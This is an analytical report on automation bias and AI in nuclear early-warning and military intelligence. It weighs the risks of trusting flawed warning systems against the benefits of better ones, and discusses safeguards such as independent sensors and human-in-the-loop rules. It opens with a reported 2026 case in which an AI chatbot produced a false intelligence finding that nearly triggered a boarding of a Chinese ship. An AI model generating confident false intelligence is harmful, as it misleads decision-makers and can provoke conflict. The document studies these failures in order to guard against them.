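In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relies on four anonymous sources.

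*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format of an intelligence report and sent it to others in the military.

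Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is a guess about how China would have responded if the boarding had gone ahead.

No official has publicly confirmed or denied the account in the September coverage. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts but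 no government statement.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Without those details, we can't tell how obvious the mistake should have been or whether that chatbot had a good record.

Chatbots were well known to make things up. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. The analyst trusted the answer anyway, or at least did not check it well enough to find the error. None of the accounts explains why. The analyst may have been in a hurry, had good results from the chatbot before, or found the answer plausible in the middle of a war.

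The commanders' trust is a separate matter, because they may not have known that AI was involved. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN text saying that officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report just before the operation. To the commanders, it looked like an ordinary intelligence report. If they trusted it because such reports had usually been sound, their trust was based on the past work of human analysts.

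This is a problem for anyone who counts on people to be suspicious of new or faulty AI. A commander can't discount a chatbot's conclusions without knowing they came from a chatbot. Officers in a warning system could face the same problem if software wrote the assessments that analysts used to write, in the same format.

Officials found the error by going back to the intelligence behind the report, so the evidence that exposed it had been available from the start. General distrust of AI apparently did not prompt this review, because they learned about the AI only through it. They may have checked because boarding a Chinese ship was so serious, though the published accounts do not say so. They also had time to review the evidence before anyone reached the ship, which a president facing a report of incoming missiles would not have.

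### Trust that a machine has not earned

Of these cases, only the *Royal Majesty* clearly fits the pattern of reliability leading to too much trust, and even there the second officer had little experience of the system's good record. The Patriot operators trusted their system partly because of an old success, but also because their rules and training required them to act quickly. In the Chinese ship episode, there is no evidence that anyone had come to trust the chatbot because it had been reliable, and the commanders may not have known they were relying on it.

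Other examples in the CSET study differ on whether trust came from a system's reliability. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company's president tested the system. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while reading emails and making calls. His trust came from seeing the system work well. In Britain, by contrast, the Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Despite substantial evidence against the system, those who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were thieves than that the system was wrong.

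These cases weaken the claim that a machine's known flaws will protect people from its mistakes. Reliability may still affect trust, since people might trust a better machine even more. But people who already act on many of a flawed system's false alarms cannot become much more trusting. The danger Miller describes is greatest for crews who have learned to question nearly every alarm. The Patriot and Aegis cases suggest that whether crews learn to do so depends on their training and rules as well as on the machine's record.

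## The case that better warning systems are simply safer

Several people in these accidents trusted machines they had little reason to trust. If people will believe a flawed system anyway, the obvious remedy is to build one with fewer flaws. Defenders of better warning systems add that good software could give leaders more time, and that distrust also causes harm. They can test part of their case in aviation and medicine, where researchers have measured the results of improved warnings.

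The Soviet Union provides a nuclear example of misplaced trust. Horowitz and colleagues describe a KGB computer program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American strength to show leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had engineering backgrounds, which may have made VRYAN's numbers seem more credible than other evidence. The program's poor quality does not seem to have made them wary of it.

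### Relying on another Petrov

Every false alarm is another chance for disaster, and the next officer on duty may not respond as Petrov did. Even the Cold War officers who avoided disaster seem to have needed some luck. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that simulated a nuclear war. During the exercise, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force lieutenant general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. Raising it might have confirmed Soviet fears of an attack. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and concluded that the officers in charge had acted on instinct.

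Better sensors might have put more pressure on Perroots to match the Soviet alert, because the alert was real and they would only have shown it more clearly. Nobody would choose to depend on an uninformed general, but to know that restraint was wise, Perroots needed to understand that Soviet leaders were frightened, and satellites could not have detected that.

In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) give a similar example, in which an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move and a worried official misreads the movement. They also describe a survey experiment that asked nearly 3,000 American adults whether they would support a nuclear strike on a city to end an imaginary war with Iran sooner. Support was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million. Participants knew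 the expected death toll, but a twentyfold difference barely affected their answers. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI cannot by itself ensure that leaders give those deaths enough weight.

This result is a good reason not to expect too much from better warning systems, but it doesn't justify preferring worse ones. No group in the experiment received less accurate information, so the result can't show that such information would have led people to choose more wisely.

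### More time to decide

Better software might also make leaders less hasty. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between rapid judgments and slower deliberation. If software recognized a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to deliberate and might be less likely to launch because of a false warning. Messmer also expects that AI could give leaders more time to calm a crisis.

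Barrett and colleagues' model of inadvertent war gives a rough idea of how much a few more minutes might help. In the case described earlier, about 40% of alarms were still unresolved when the president had to decide. With two more minutes, the share would fall to about 22%. The president would then have to judge fewer false alarms, however much the president trusted the system.

The source of those minutes is less clear. Sankaran notes that satellites already detect a launch within seconds, and he expects AI to speed up warning only incrementally. Most of the time saved would therefore have to come from assessment, when analysts question the report. If software did that work, the president might gain two minutes to think about a conclusion that nobody had examined. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought the existing system already left decision-makers "simply to endorse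 the claim of the sensors".

Commanders could also save time by launching faster once the president has decided. Horowitz and colleagues point out that this would let leaders wait longer before deciding, but that cutting steps before a launch could also remove safeguards against a mistake.

An enemy's use of AI may also leave less time to check a warning. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams (2026) warns that AI could speed up decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. She doubts that human control would then mean much. But if events speed up anyway, a country that keeps its old software will have even less time to check a warning. Her point therefore supports agreements that slow everyone down more than it supports one country keeping a slower system.

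### Software that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm

Sankaran proposes an AI algorithm that would look for evidence that a warning is false and present it to officials when they most fear an attack. Developers would train it on past false alarms and equipment failures. Agahi describes software that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that would act earlier, removing false missile tracks before an alarm reached senior officers.

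Such a program would probably have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, because the displays contradicted the sensors and the missile counts they showed followed no pattern. It might have done worse with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which flew like a missile, or with the moon over Greenland, which nobody had considered as a possible cause.

Warning software could learn a great deal about harmless events from the thousands that NORAD reviewed in routine conferences, but developers would have few serious false alarms to train it on. They would also have no data from real missile attacks on the United States, so nobody could measure how often the software would wrongly dismiss one.

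If the program argued against every alarm, officers would learn to ignore it, because it would also object during a real attack. It therefore has to let some alarms through without objection, and people may then trust those alarms too much. Suppose the program correctly objects to nine out of ten false alarms from the quiet system described earlier, which raises one false alarm a century, and wrongly objects to 1% of real attacks. If attacks come once in a thousand years, an alarm the program doesn't object to is about 50% likely to be real, compared with 9% for an alarm from the quiet system alone.

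Officers would then have good reason to take the remaining alarms more seriously, as Nina Miller's argument implies. Even if they acted on every one, they would launch by mistake only once in a thousand years. That would be safer than before if they had acted on more than one in ten of the quiet system's false alarms, and more dangerous if they had acted on fewer.

The proposal still has an advantage over a system that only reports attacks less often. The program can give an officer a specific reason for doubt to check, such as a conflicting sensor reading, whereas Petrov had to work out his own reasons within minutes.

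### What distrust costs

The cry-wolf experiments show that people who distrust their equipment ignore true warnings along with false ones. Distrust can also make a false alarm more dangerous, because an officer who does not believe software will get no help from it when it correctly reports that a flash is sunlight.

Horowitz calls this problem a *trust gap*, in which people trust a technology less than its performance deserves. He expects people to be overconfident in many new technologies at first, then to trust them too little, and finally to have accurate expectations. His example is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading guns to repeating and breech-loading rifles that already worked well. Their caution probably made their army less effective.

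Yet Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might be a useful hedge against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. This would help only if people doubted the software mainly when it reported an attack. If they were just as doubtful when it classified an alarm as false, the hedge could backfire. Horowitz's three periods are a conceptual model, and he acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

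#### Governments that fear they will miss an attack

A government that cannot rely on its warning systems may take other risks to make sure it can retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues describe Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system often called the "dead hand". Accounts differ about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. In the usual version, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the military's General Staff, it would give duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch.

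According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to reassure their own leaders. With retaliation guaranteed, leaders who received an ambiguous warning would feel less pressure to use their missiles before losing them. If this account is right, doubtful warnings were part of the reason the Soviet Union built a system that could leave the decision to fire to a few isolated officers.

However, Perimeter may have been safer than launching on a doubtful warning, because leaders could wait for proof of an attack. It is therefore not a clear case of distrust leading to greater danger. Better satellites might not have removed the need for it, since even a perfectly reliable warning could have come too late to save the leadership.

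Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, because they feared a surprise strike on their nuclear forces. China was investing in AI decision-support systems partly for this reason. A government with these priorities would tend to make its warning system more sensitive and accept more false alarms. Better sensors could let it catch more real attacks without more false alarms.

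Critics can reply that the underlying problem is vulnerable weapons. Horowitz thinks countries that are confident their forces would survive a first strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. A country with submarines safely at sea can wait to respond even if its warning system is poor. More survivable weapons might therefore reduce the danger as much as better warnings would, but that is no reason not to improve the warnings too.

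### Airliners flown into the ground

Aviation offers a better test of whether improved warnings save lives, because its accidents are common enough to count. In a *controlled flight into terrain*, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realizing the danger. US airlines have had to carry ground-proximity warning systems since 1974. Engineers later added a function that checks the terrain ahead and warns pilots of a mountain much earlier.

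In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. Two government studies then found that an improved terrain warning system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they examined, and US regulators required it on most turbine-powered airplanes by March 2005. Potter (2006) wrote in *SE001*, a report to an American aviation safety group, that no US-registered airplane with the system had yet flown into terrain in this way.

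Longer records also show a large decline. The Flight Safety Foundation cites an Airbus analysis in which the accident rate fell sevenfold between 1997 and 2017. The American business aviation association NBAA (2026) credits the warnings with a 98% reduction in such incidents among airlines over two decades. But other equipment improved too. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports an 87% lower rate of fatal terrain accidents for third-generation jets than for second-generation ones, and credits electronic cockpit displays and flight management computers as well as terrain warnings.

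Comparisons between regions have the same problem. Don Bateman, chief engineer at Honeywell, which makes the improved system, told FlightGlobal that the risk was one accident in 93 million flights for North American and western European airlines, where the equipment was compulsory. In much of the rest of the world, where fewer older aircraft had it, the risk was one in 16 million. The sixfold difference may also reflect better airports and training. Bateman also knew of more than 30 incidents in which the system warned crews of terrain in time, which is more direct evidence that it helped.

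If pilots grew complacent about mountains because they trusted the new system, this was not enough to cancel its benefits. Defenders of better nuclear warning systems want this kind of overall result. But pilots who believe a false terrain alarm usually just climb unnecessarily. The accident figures therefore show mainly that better systems miss fewer dangers. They provide very little evidence about Miller's concern that people will do something terrible because they believe a false alarm.

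Harm from distrust is also harder to find in aviation than one might expect. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found false and nuisance warnings to be about seven times as common as genuine ones. The regulator feared that pilots would delay responding to a "pull up" command, but in all 12 genuine cases for which it had flight data, crews reacted well within the expected time.

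Twelve cases are too few to rule out a serious problem, since pilots who reacted too late one time in five could still, by luck, react in time in all twelve. But the result makes sense, because an unnecessary climb does little harm and ignoring a real warning can kill everyone aboard. Pilots should therefore obey even an alarm that is false seven times out of eight.

### The disabled warning at Guam

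Nuisance alarms contributed to one disaster. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into the ground while approaching Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people aboard died, according to FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. Guam's radar computer could warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low, but officials had deliberately turned that warning off across almost all the island's airspace.

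NTSB's *GUAM ARTS-11A MSAW CHRONOLOGY* (1997) explains that the warning was restricted to a ring one nautical mile wide, 54 miles from the radar, to get rid of nuisance alarms. Staff reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure until someone found a better solution. The restriction took effect in February 1995, and a new version of the software kept it in 1996. An inspection noted the restriction in July 1995, but the warning was still off when Flight 801 crashed two years later.

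Accident investigators concluded that a working warning system would have sounded an alarm about 64 seconds before the KAL801 crash. They judged this long enough for the controller to alert the airport tower, the tower to radio the crew and the crew to avoid the ground (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

But they assumed that the controller would probably have noticed the alarm. When the Federal Aviation Administration restored the warning system 17 days after the crash, the system produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day, even after adjustments to reduce them. At that rate, controllers would have received about 16,000 nuisance alarms in the two and a half years before the crash, and they might well have stopped paying attention.

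The crew had callouts from the aircraft's own ground-proximity system. The first officer and flight engineer noticed them, and the first officer called for the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. Investigators gave the crew's failures as the probable cause and the disabled warning as a contributing factor.

Guam is therefore a stronger argument for improving warnings than for adding more of them. If the system had produced few nuisance alarms, officials would have had no reason to turn it off, and controllers would have had less reason to ignore it. Frequent errors can maintain skepticism only up to a point, because people may eventually get rid of the alarm.

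### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial provides stronger evidence about AI because it compared randomly chosen groups. Gommers and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*) followed about 106,000 women who had breast X-rays. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. The AI group did not have more false alarms.

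For every 1,000 women with cancer, screening with AI would find about 67 more. With the same equipment, a radiologist can usually catch more cancers only by flagging more doubtful images, which also produces more false alarms. Here AI avoided that trade-off by analyzing the images better, and optimists hope it will do the same for missile warning.

The Swedish trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so its result already includes the effect of any complacency the AI caused. Earlier clinical experiments found that doctors did worse when researchers deliberately gave them bad advice, but they could not show how often bad advice would occur in normal use. In the Swedish trial, the AI made mistakes at its natural rate, and the group that used it still did better overall.

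Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even a trial this large could miss a very rare kind of failure. If about half the women had AI-supported screening, a failure that never appeared among them could still happen as often as once in 18,000 screenings.

### Whether the comparison holds for nuclear warning

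The main objection to these comparisons is that nuclear warning lacks the conditions that made the other systems successful.

| | Terrain warnings | Breast screening | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false alarm | Usually an unnecessary climb | More tests for a healthy woman | At worst, a mistaken launch |
| Ignoring a true alarm | A probable crash | A later diagnosis | Lost time for precautions, though submarines could still retaliate |
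| Real dangers to learn from | Some every year | Many every year | No missile attack on the United States so far |

Engineers improved terrain warnings by studying large numbers of them. Honeywell's equipment records flight data from 20 seconds before each alert until ten seconds after it. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) describes an analysis of these records from more than 18 million flights. It found that 57% of alerts of one type were false, mainly because of wrong altitude readings or faulty switches. It also found that 98% of alerts of another type occurred on aircraft that had older software, or that lacked satellite navigation or a more accurate altitude calculation. Airlines can use findings like these to identify what to fix.

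Nuclear warning crews cannot learn in this way from real attacks. Horowitz and colleagues worry that a system that performs well throughout peacetime could give leaders a false sense of security, even though they would have almost no evidence of how it would work in a crisis.

Defenders of better systems can answer that foreign missile tests, routine detections and past false alarms provide some feedback. The old system hasn't been tested by an attack either. Nobody knows how its crews would behave in a severe crisis, so keeping it is also a gamble.

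The objection also concerns the size of the loss. Crashes into terrain by larger aircraft killed 892 people from 2008 to 2017, according to figures the Flight Safety Foundation cites. One mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, which would outweigh everything better warnings had saved. An airline that loses one aircraft can find the cause and fix the rest of its fleet, but a country might not get the chance to correct its system after a mistaken launch.

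This is a strong reason to demand more testing before replacing a nuclear warning system, but it does not show that the old system is safer. A mistaken launch would do the same harm, *L*, whichever system caused it. If a system causes *M* mistaken launches per year on average, its expected harm per year from them is *M* × *L*. The system with the lower *M* therefore does less expected harm through false alarms, however large *L* is.

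The size of the loss matters more when a new system has other benefits. If it saves time or detects more real attacks but makes mistaken launches more likely, even a small increase in *M* could cancel those benefits. Governments should therefore not accept a greater risk of mistaken launch in exchange for speed.

Critics are right that a rare false alarm is dangerous when everyone believes it, but this does not by itself show that the new system increases the total danger. If false alarms become rare enough, the new system is safer even if people act on every one.

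## Ways to keep independent doubt in a trusted system

No government could show from experience that its false alarms are rare enough for people to safely act on every warning. Warning systems therefore still need people who can recognize false alarms, and distrusting the equipment in general is a poor way to do that. An officer who dismisses half of all alarms because the equipment is bad will act on fewer false ones but will also ignore half of all real attacks. An officer who can check a separate radar might reject 19 in 20 false alarms but only 1 in 20 real attacks.

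The second officer does better because he or she is less likely to make the same errors as the machine. Someone who sees only what the machine displays will usually be wrong when it is wrong. Safeguards can reduce the false-alarm rate, the share of false alarms that people act on, or the overlap between human and machine errors. Reducing the overlap also leads people to act on a smaller share of false alarms, without making them ignore true warnings.

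### A second kind of sensor

American procedures already require radar or another kind of sensor to confirm an infrared satellite's report. This lowers the false-alarm rate for senior officers, because unconfirmed reports should not reach them. It also makes the sensors less likely to share an error, since sunlight that resembles a missile in infrared produces no radar echo.

Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each raise ten false alarms a year, at random and for unrelated reasons. If a radar detection counts as confirmation when it comes within ten minutes after the satellite's report, a false alarm will get a false confirmation about once in 530 years. Now suppose that one in 100 of the satellites' false alarms comes from a fault that also makes the radars seem to agree. False confirmations will then happen about once in ten years. Improving either network would barely help,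 because nearly all the false confirmations would come from the shared fault.

Software that merges all the data in one model can introduce a fault of this kind. A bad update could distort both reports at once, and test data that entered the model could look like evidence from every sensor. The model might also treat a radar that detects nothing as broken and report an attack with high confidence. To prevent this, designers can send each sensor's report directly to the crew and provide the merged assessment as a supplement. In November 1979, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command quickly rejected the false attack warning because they had direct sensor data.

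Separate displays take longer to read, and separate programs may still share a weakness if developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. A second sensor also can't correct a false alarm caused by a real object. Radar would have confirmed that the Norwegian rocket of 1995 was in flight, but not that it was harmless.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning can also cause a real attack to be missed or confirmed late. If two sensors each detect 95% of attacks independently, only about 90% of attacks will be detected by both. Radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and an enemy could destroy them first.

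### Warnings that state a probability

A graded warning gives the probability of an attack instead of simply announcing one. It is meant to lower the acted-on share by showing people when an alarm from a good system is still probably false. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × strength of the evidence

The strength of an alarm as evidence is how many times more likely it is to sound in a week with an attack than in a week without one. For the quiet system, that ratio is about 5,200. In an ordinary week, an alarm raises the odds of an attack from about 1 to 52,000 to 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. In a crisis week, it raises the chance from 1% to 98%.

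A display that listed the starting odds separately from the strength of the evidence would show the president that the 98% depends on a political guess as well as on the sensors. Officials could then see how a lower guess would change the result. If the display showed only the final percentage, they might think it came from the satellites alone.

There is little evidence that such displays would change what people do. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, the kind of reliability information students received did not significantly affect how often they obeyed an alert without checking.

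The figure of 5,200 is an estimate that nobody can test against real attacks. Rules can also undo the benefit of a graded warning. If officers must prepare bombers whenever the probability passes 10%, they will soon treat the display as a simple alarm that sounds at 10%.

### Training with a machine that fails

Crews rarely see a very reliable system make a mistake, but trainers can show them mistakes in a simulator. This should lower the share of false alarms that crews act on. It can also reduce the overlap between the system's errors and the crew's if crews learn to look for separate evidence.

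In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the idea on engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed repair steps. The students could always check whether the aid was wrong by looking up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it work perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last.

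| | Students who saw the aid miss faults in training | Students who were only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The training made students watch more closely while the aid was silent, but it did not make them more suspicious of its diagnoses. A single miss during the test had almost the same effect on the other group.

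In a 2006 experiment by Bahner, Manzey and Hueper, students whose aid gave false diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful while it was silent.

Training therefore has to include the errors officers should learn to catch. A drill in which satellites miss an attack would teach officers to worry when there is no alarm, but not to question an alarm when it comes. Tao Burga's thesis experiment fits this pattern, since one overstated risk was enough to restore people's caution about the next.

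The 2008 experiment, which had only 23 usable participants, also suggests why training may not be enough. Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from a wider set of studies that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They can still make it less common, as happened in the 2006 experiment and with Skitka's briefing on automation bias.

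The share of drills that simulate real attacks also matters. If every drill turns out to be a false alarm, crews may learn to dismiss real attacks. If half of the drills simulate attacks, crews get used to an alarm that is right half the time, although outside drills the quiet system's alarms would be right only 9% of the time in an ordinary year.

Training can cause false alarms. In November 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live system. Trainers therefore need a simulator with no connection to the live displays, or the drills could add to the false alarms they are supposed to protect against.

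### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who already knows the software's result may look mainly for evidence that fits it. To avoid this, the analyst could examine the sensor data and record a judgment before seeing the result. This is meant to make the analyst less likely to make the same errors as the software.

Suppose analysts who see the software's verdict first accept half of its false alarms, but analysts who judge the data without seeing the verdict would mistake only one in 20 of them for an attack. If an alarm could go further only when the software and the analyst both indicated an attack, having analysts judge the data first would cut the share of false alarms passing this stage from 50% to 5%.

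The evidence for this is indirect. People in the aircraft-identification surveys followed wrong advice less often than Skitka's students did, perhaps partly because they had to answer first, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

Having analysts judge a detection before they see the software's assessment would be hard to arrange in a command post, because a sounding alarm already reveals that assessment. Analysts would have to classify detections all the time, without knowing which ones the software had flagged as dangerous. NORAD held about twelve routine conferences a day in early 1980, so there could be plenty of harmless events to judge. Regular classification would keep analysts in practice and show who was good at recognizing ordinary launches.

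Having analysts judge the data before they see the computer's conclusion takes time, and it does not help when false data are convincing. An analyst who looked only at NORAD's display in November 1979 could have independently concluded that an attack was under way. Commanders might then have been more confident because a person and a computer agreed, even though both had used the same false data.

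### Explanations

Software can also explain its conclusion, as the Defense Innovation Unit requires for its proposed missile-warning tools. An explanation reduces the overlap between the software's errors and its reviewers' errors only if it leads someone to discover an error. If it merely makes the conclusion sound reasonable, it may raise the share of false alarms that people act on.

In the clinical trial described earlier, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that biased AI advice did to doctors' diagnoses. The students who followed a false diagnosis after checking every relevant reading may show why. They already had the relevant information, so an explanation might not have helped them.

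An explanation may also leave out what produced the answer, as GPT-3.5's sometimes seemed to in Burga's survey. Even an accurate explanation is only as reliable as the data behind it. Software that received the test data of November 1979 could have explained in detail why more than 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be approaching.

A list of the evidence for and against an attack would probably be more useful than an argument that one is under way. The list might show that two satellites had reported launches, but that a particular radar that should have seen the missiles four minutes ago had not. An officer could check this by calling the radar station, whereas a general statement that the pattern resembles an attack is harder to check. The check would still fail if the list came from a corrupted source or nobody had time to call.

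### More time and less need to launch early

The measures so far are meant to change what people believe. Longer decision times and different launch policies can reduce the danger even if people believe every alarm.

In Barrett and colleagues' model of the crisis case described earlier, about 40% of false alarms are still unresolved when the president must decide, but only about 1% would remain so after 16 minutes. Even if leaders launched on every unresolved alarm, waiting that long would cut mistaken launches by a factor of about 40. This assumes that crews keep making progress and that the fault behind the alarm does not also distort their checks.

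Waiting to launch until warheads explode would protect against nearly all false alarms, because a faulty computer cannot make a warhead explode. If leaders had a firm policy of waiting, they would not launch on a false warning of missiles, however much they trusted the system that raised it, and within about half an hour the absence of explosions would show that the warning was false.

The policy risks letting a real attack destroy land-based missiles in their silos and kill the leaders who would order retaliation. The United States could still retaliate from submarines, but a country with few weapons that would survive an attack might not accept that risk. Leaders could also abandon the policy in a crisis. People could still act on a false alarm in other ways, such as preparing bombers, which might alarm an enemy.

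In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Such a block might have helped in June 1980, when a conference triggered preparations to launch an airborne command post even though it was meant to end a false alarm.

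AI may instead push governments to adopt launch on warning. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state might do so if it fears falling behind in AI or losing its ability to retaliate. One country's better software could then leave another country with less time to recognize a false alarm.

### What a human in the loop guarantees

The safeguard governments endorse most often is the "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person, not a machine, to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule prevents software from launching missiles in response to its own false alarm, but it doesn't limit the share of false alarms that the person acts on. A president who approved every launch the software recommended would comply with the rule and still act on every false alarm.

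The rule guarantees that a person makes the decision, but not that the person's judgment is independent. The Patriot operator who approved an attack on a friendly aircraft in 2003 was in the loop. So was the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Kahn and colleagues report in their study of automation bias that the driver was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. A missile warning officer would be paying much more attention, but might still have no evidence except the software's.

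Kimball calls the rule necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that AI also affects nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis and targeting, which a rule about the final decision does not cover.

#### American law

Congress set out current US policy in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense law for 2025. Under this section, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. It also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks. The section therefore protects the human steps that follow the president's decision, but not the independence of the information used to make it.

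In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban.

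Other parts of the draft may matter more for false alarms. They would require the military to test its AI systems in realistic conditions against enemies that adapt, and to keep a record of failures and near misses. If that record covered warning software, crews could learn about errors that happened before they joined or at other command posts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for the testing by two-thirds.

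The ban was not yet law in mid-October. At that point, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with a Senate bill that had cleared only committee.

#### The United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

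In September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

The new understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or warning systems in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Neither the 2024 statement nor the new understanding, as Bessent described it, requires the human to have evidence that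 did not come from the AI.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also look for these weaknesses without a treaty. In a nuclear *fail-safe review*, independent experts examine a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Congress required such a review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

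In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct reviews that account for AI. It argued that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI makes doubtful: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

The traditional safeguards NTI lists protect mainly against accidents and unauthorized use, so they do little to stop a launch based on a trusted false alarm. They include coded locks on weapons, switches that prevent detonation and the two-person rule, which stops anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the order is authorized, the codes are valid and the two officers carrying it out may believe the warning too.

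An AI-informed review could instead trace where each person's information comes from. This would show whether the duty officer, the general and the president all depend on one program, which counting the people in the chain of command would not reveal. Reviewers could also feed convincing false alarms into an isolated copy of the system and see how often crews passed them on. If crews stopped all of them in 60 such drills, the rule of three would put the share they passed on below about 5%. The drills could show whether new software had made crews much more credulous, but they would not rule out rare failures.

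A software update can make a review out of date, and a government can ignore the findings or keep them secret. Philanthropists could fund experimental wargames, with public results, in which former officers receive false warnings from systems with different track records. Researchers could use the games to compare several of these safeguards, for example by showing some players the software's assessment first and others the sensor data first.

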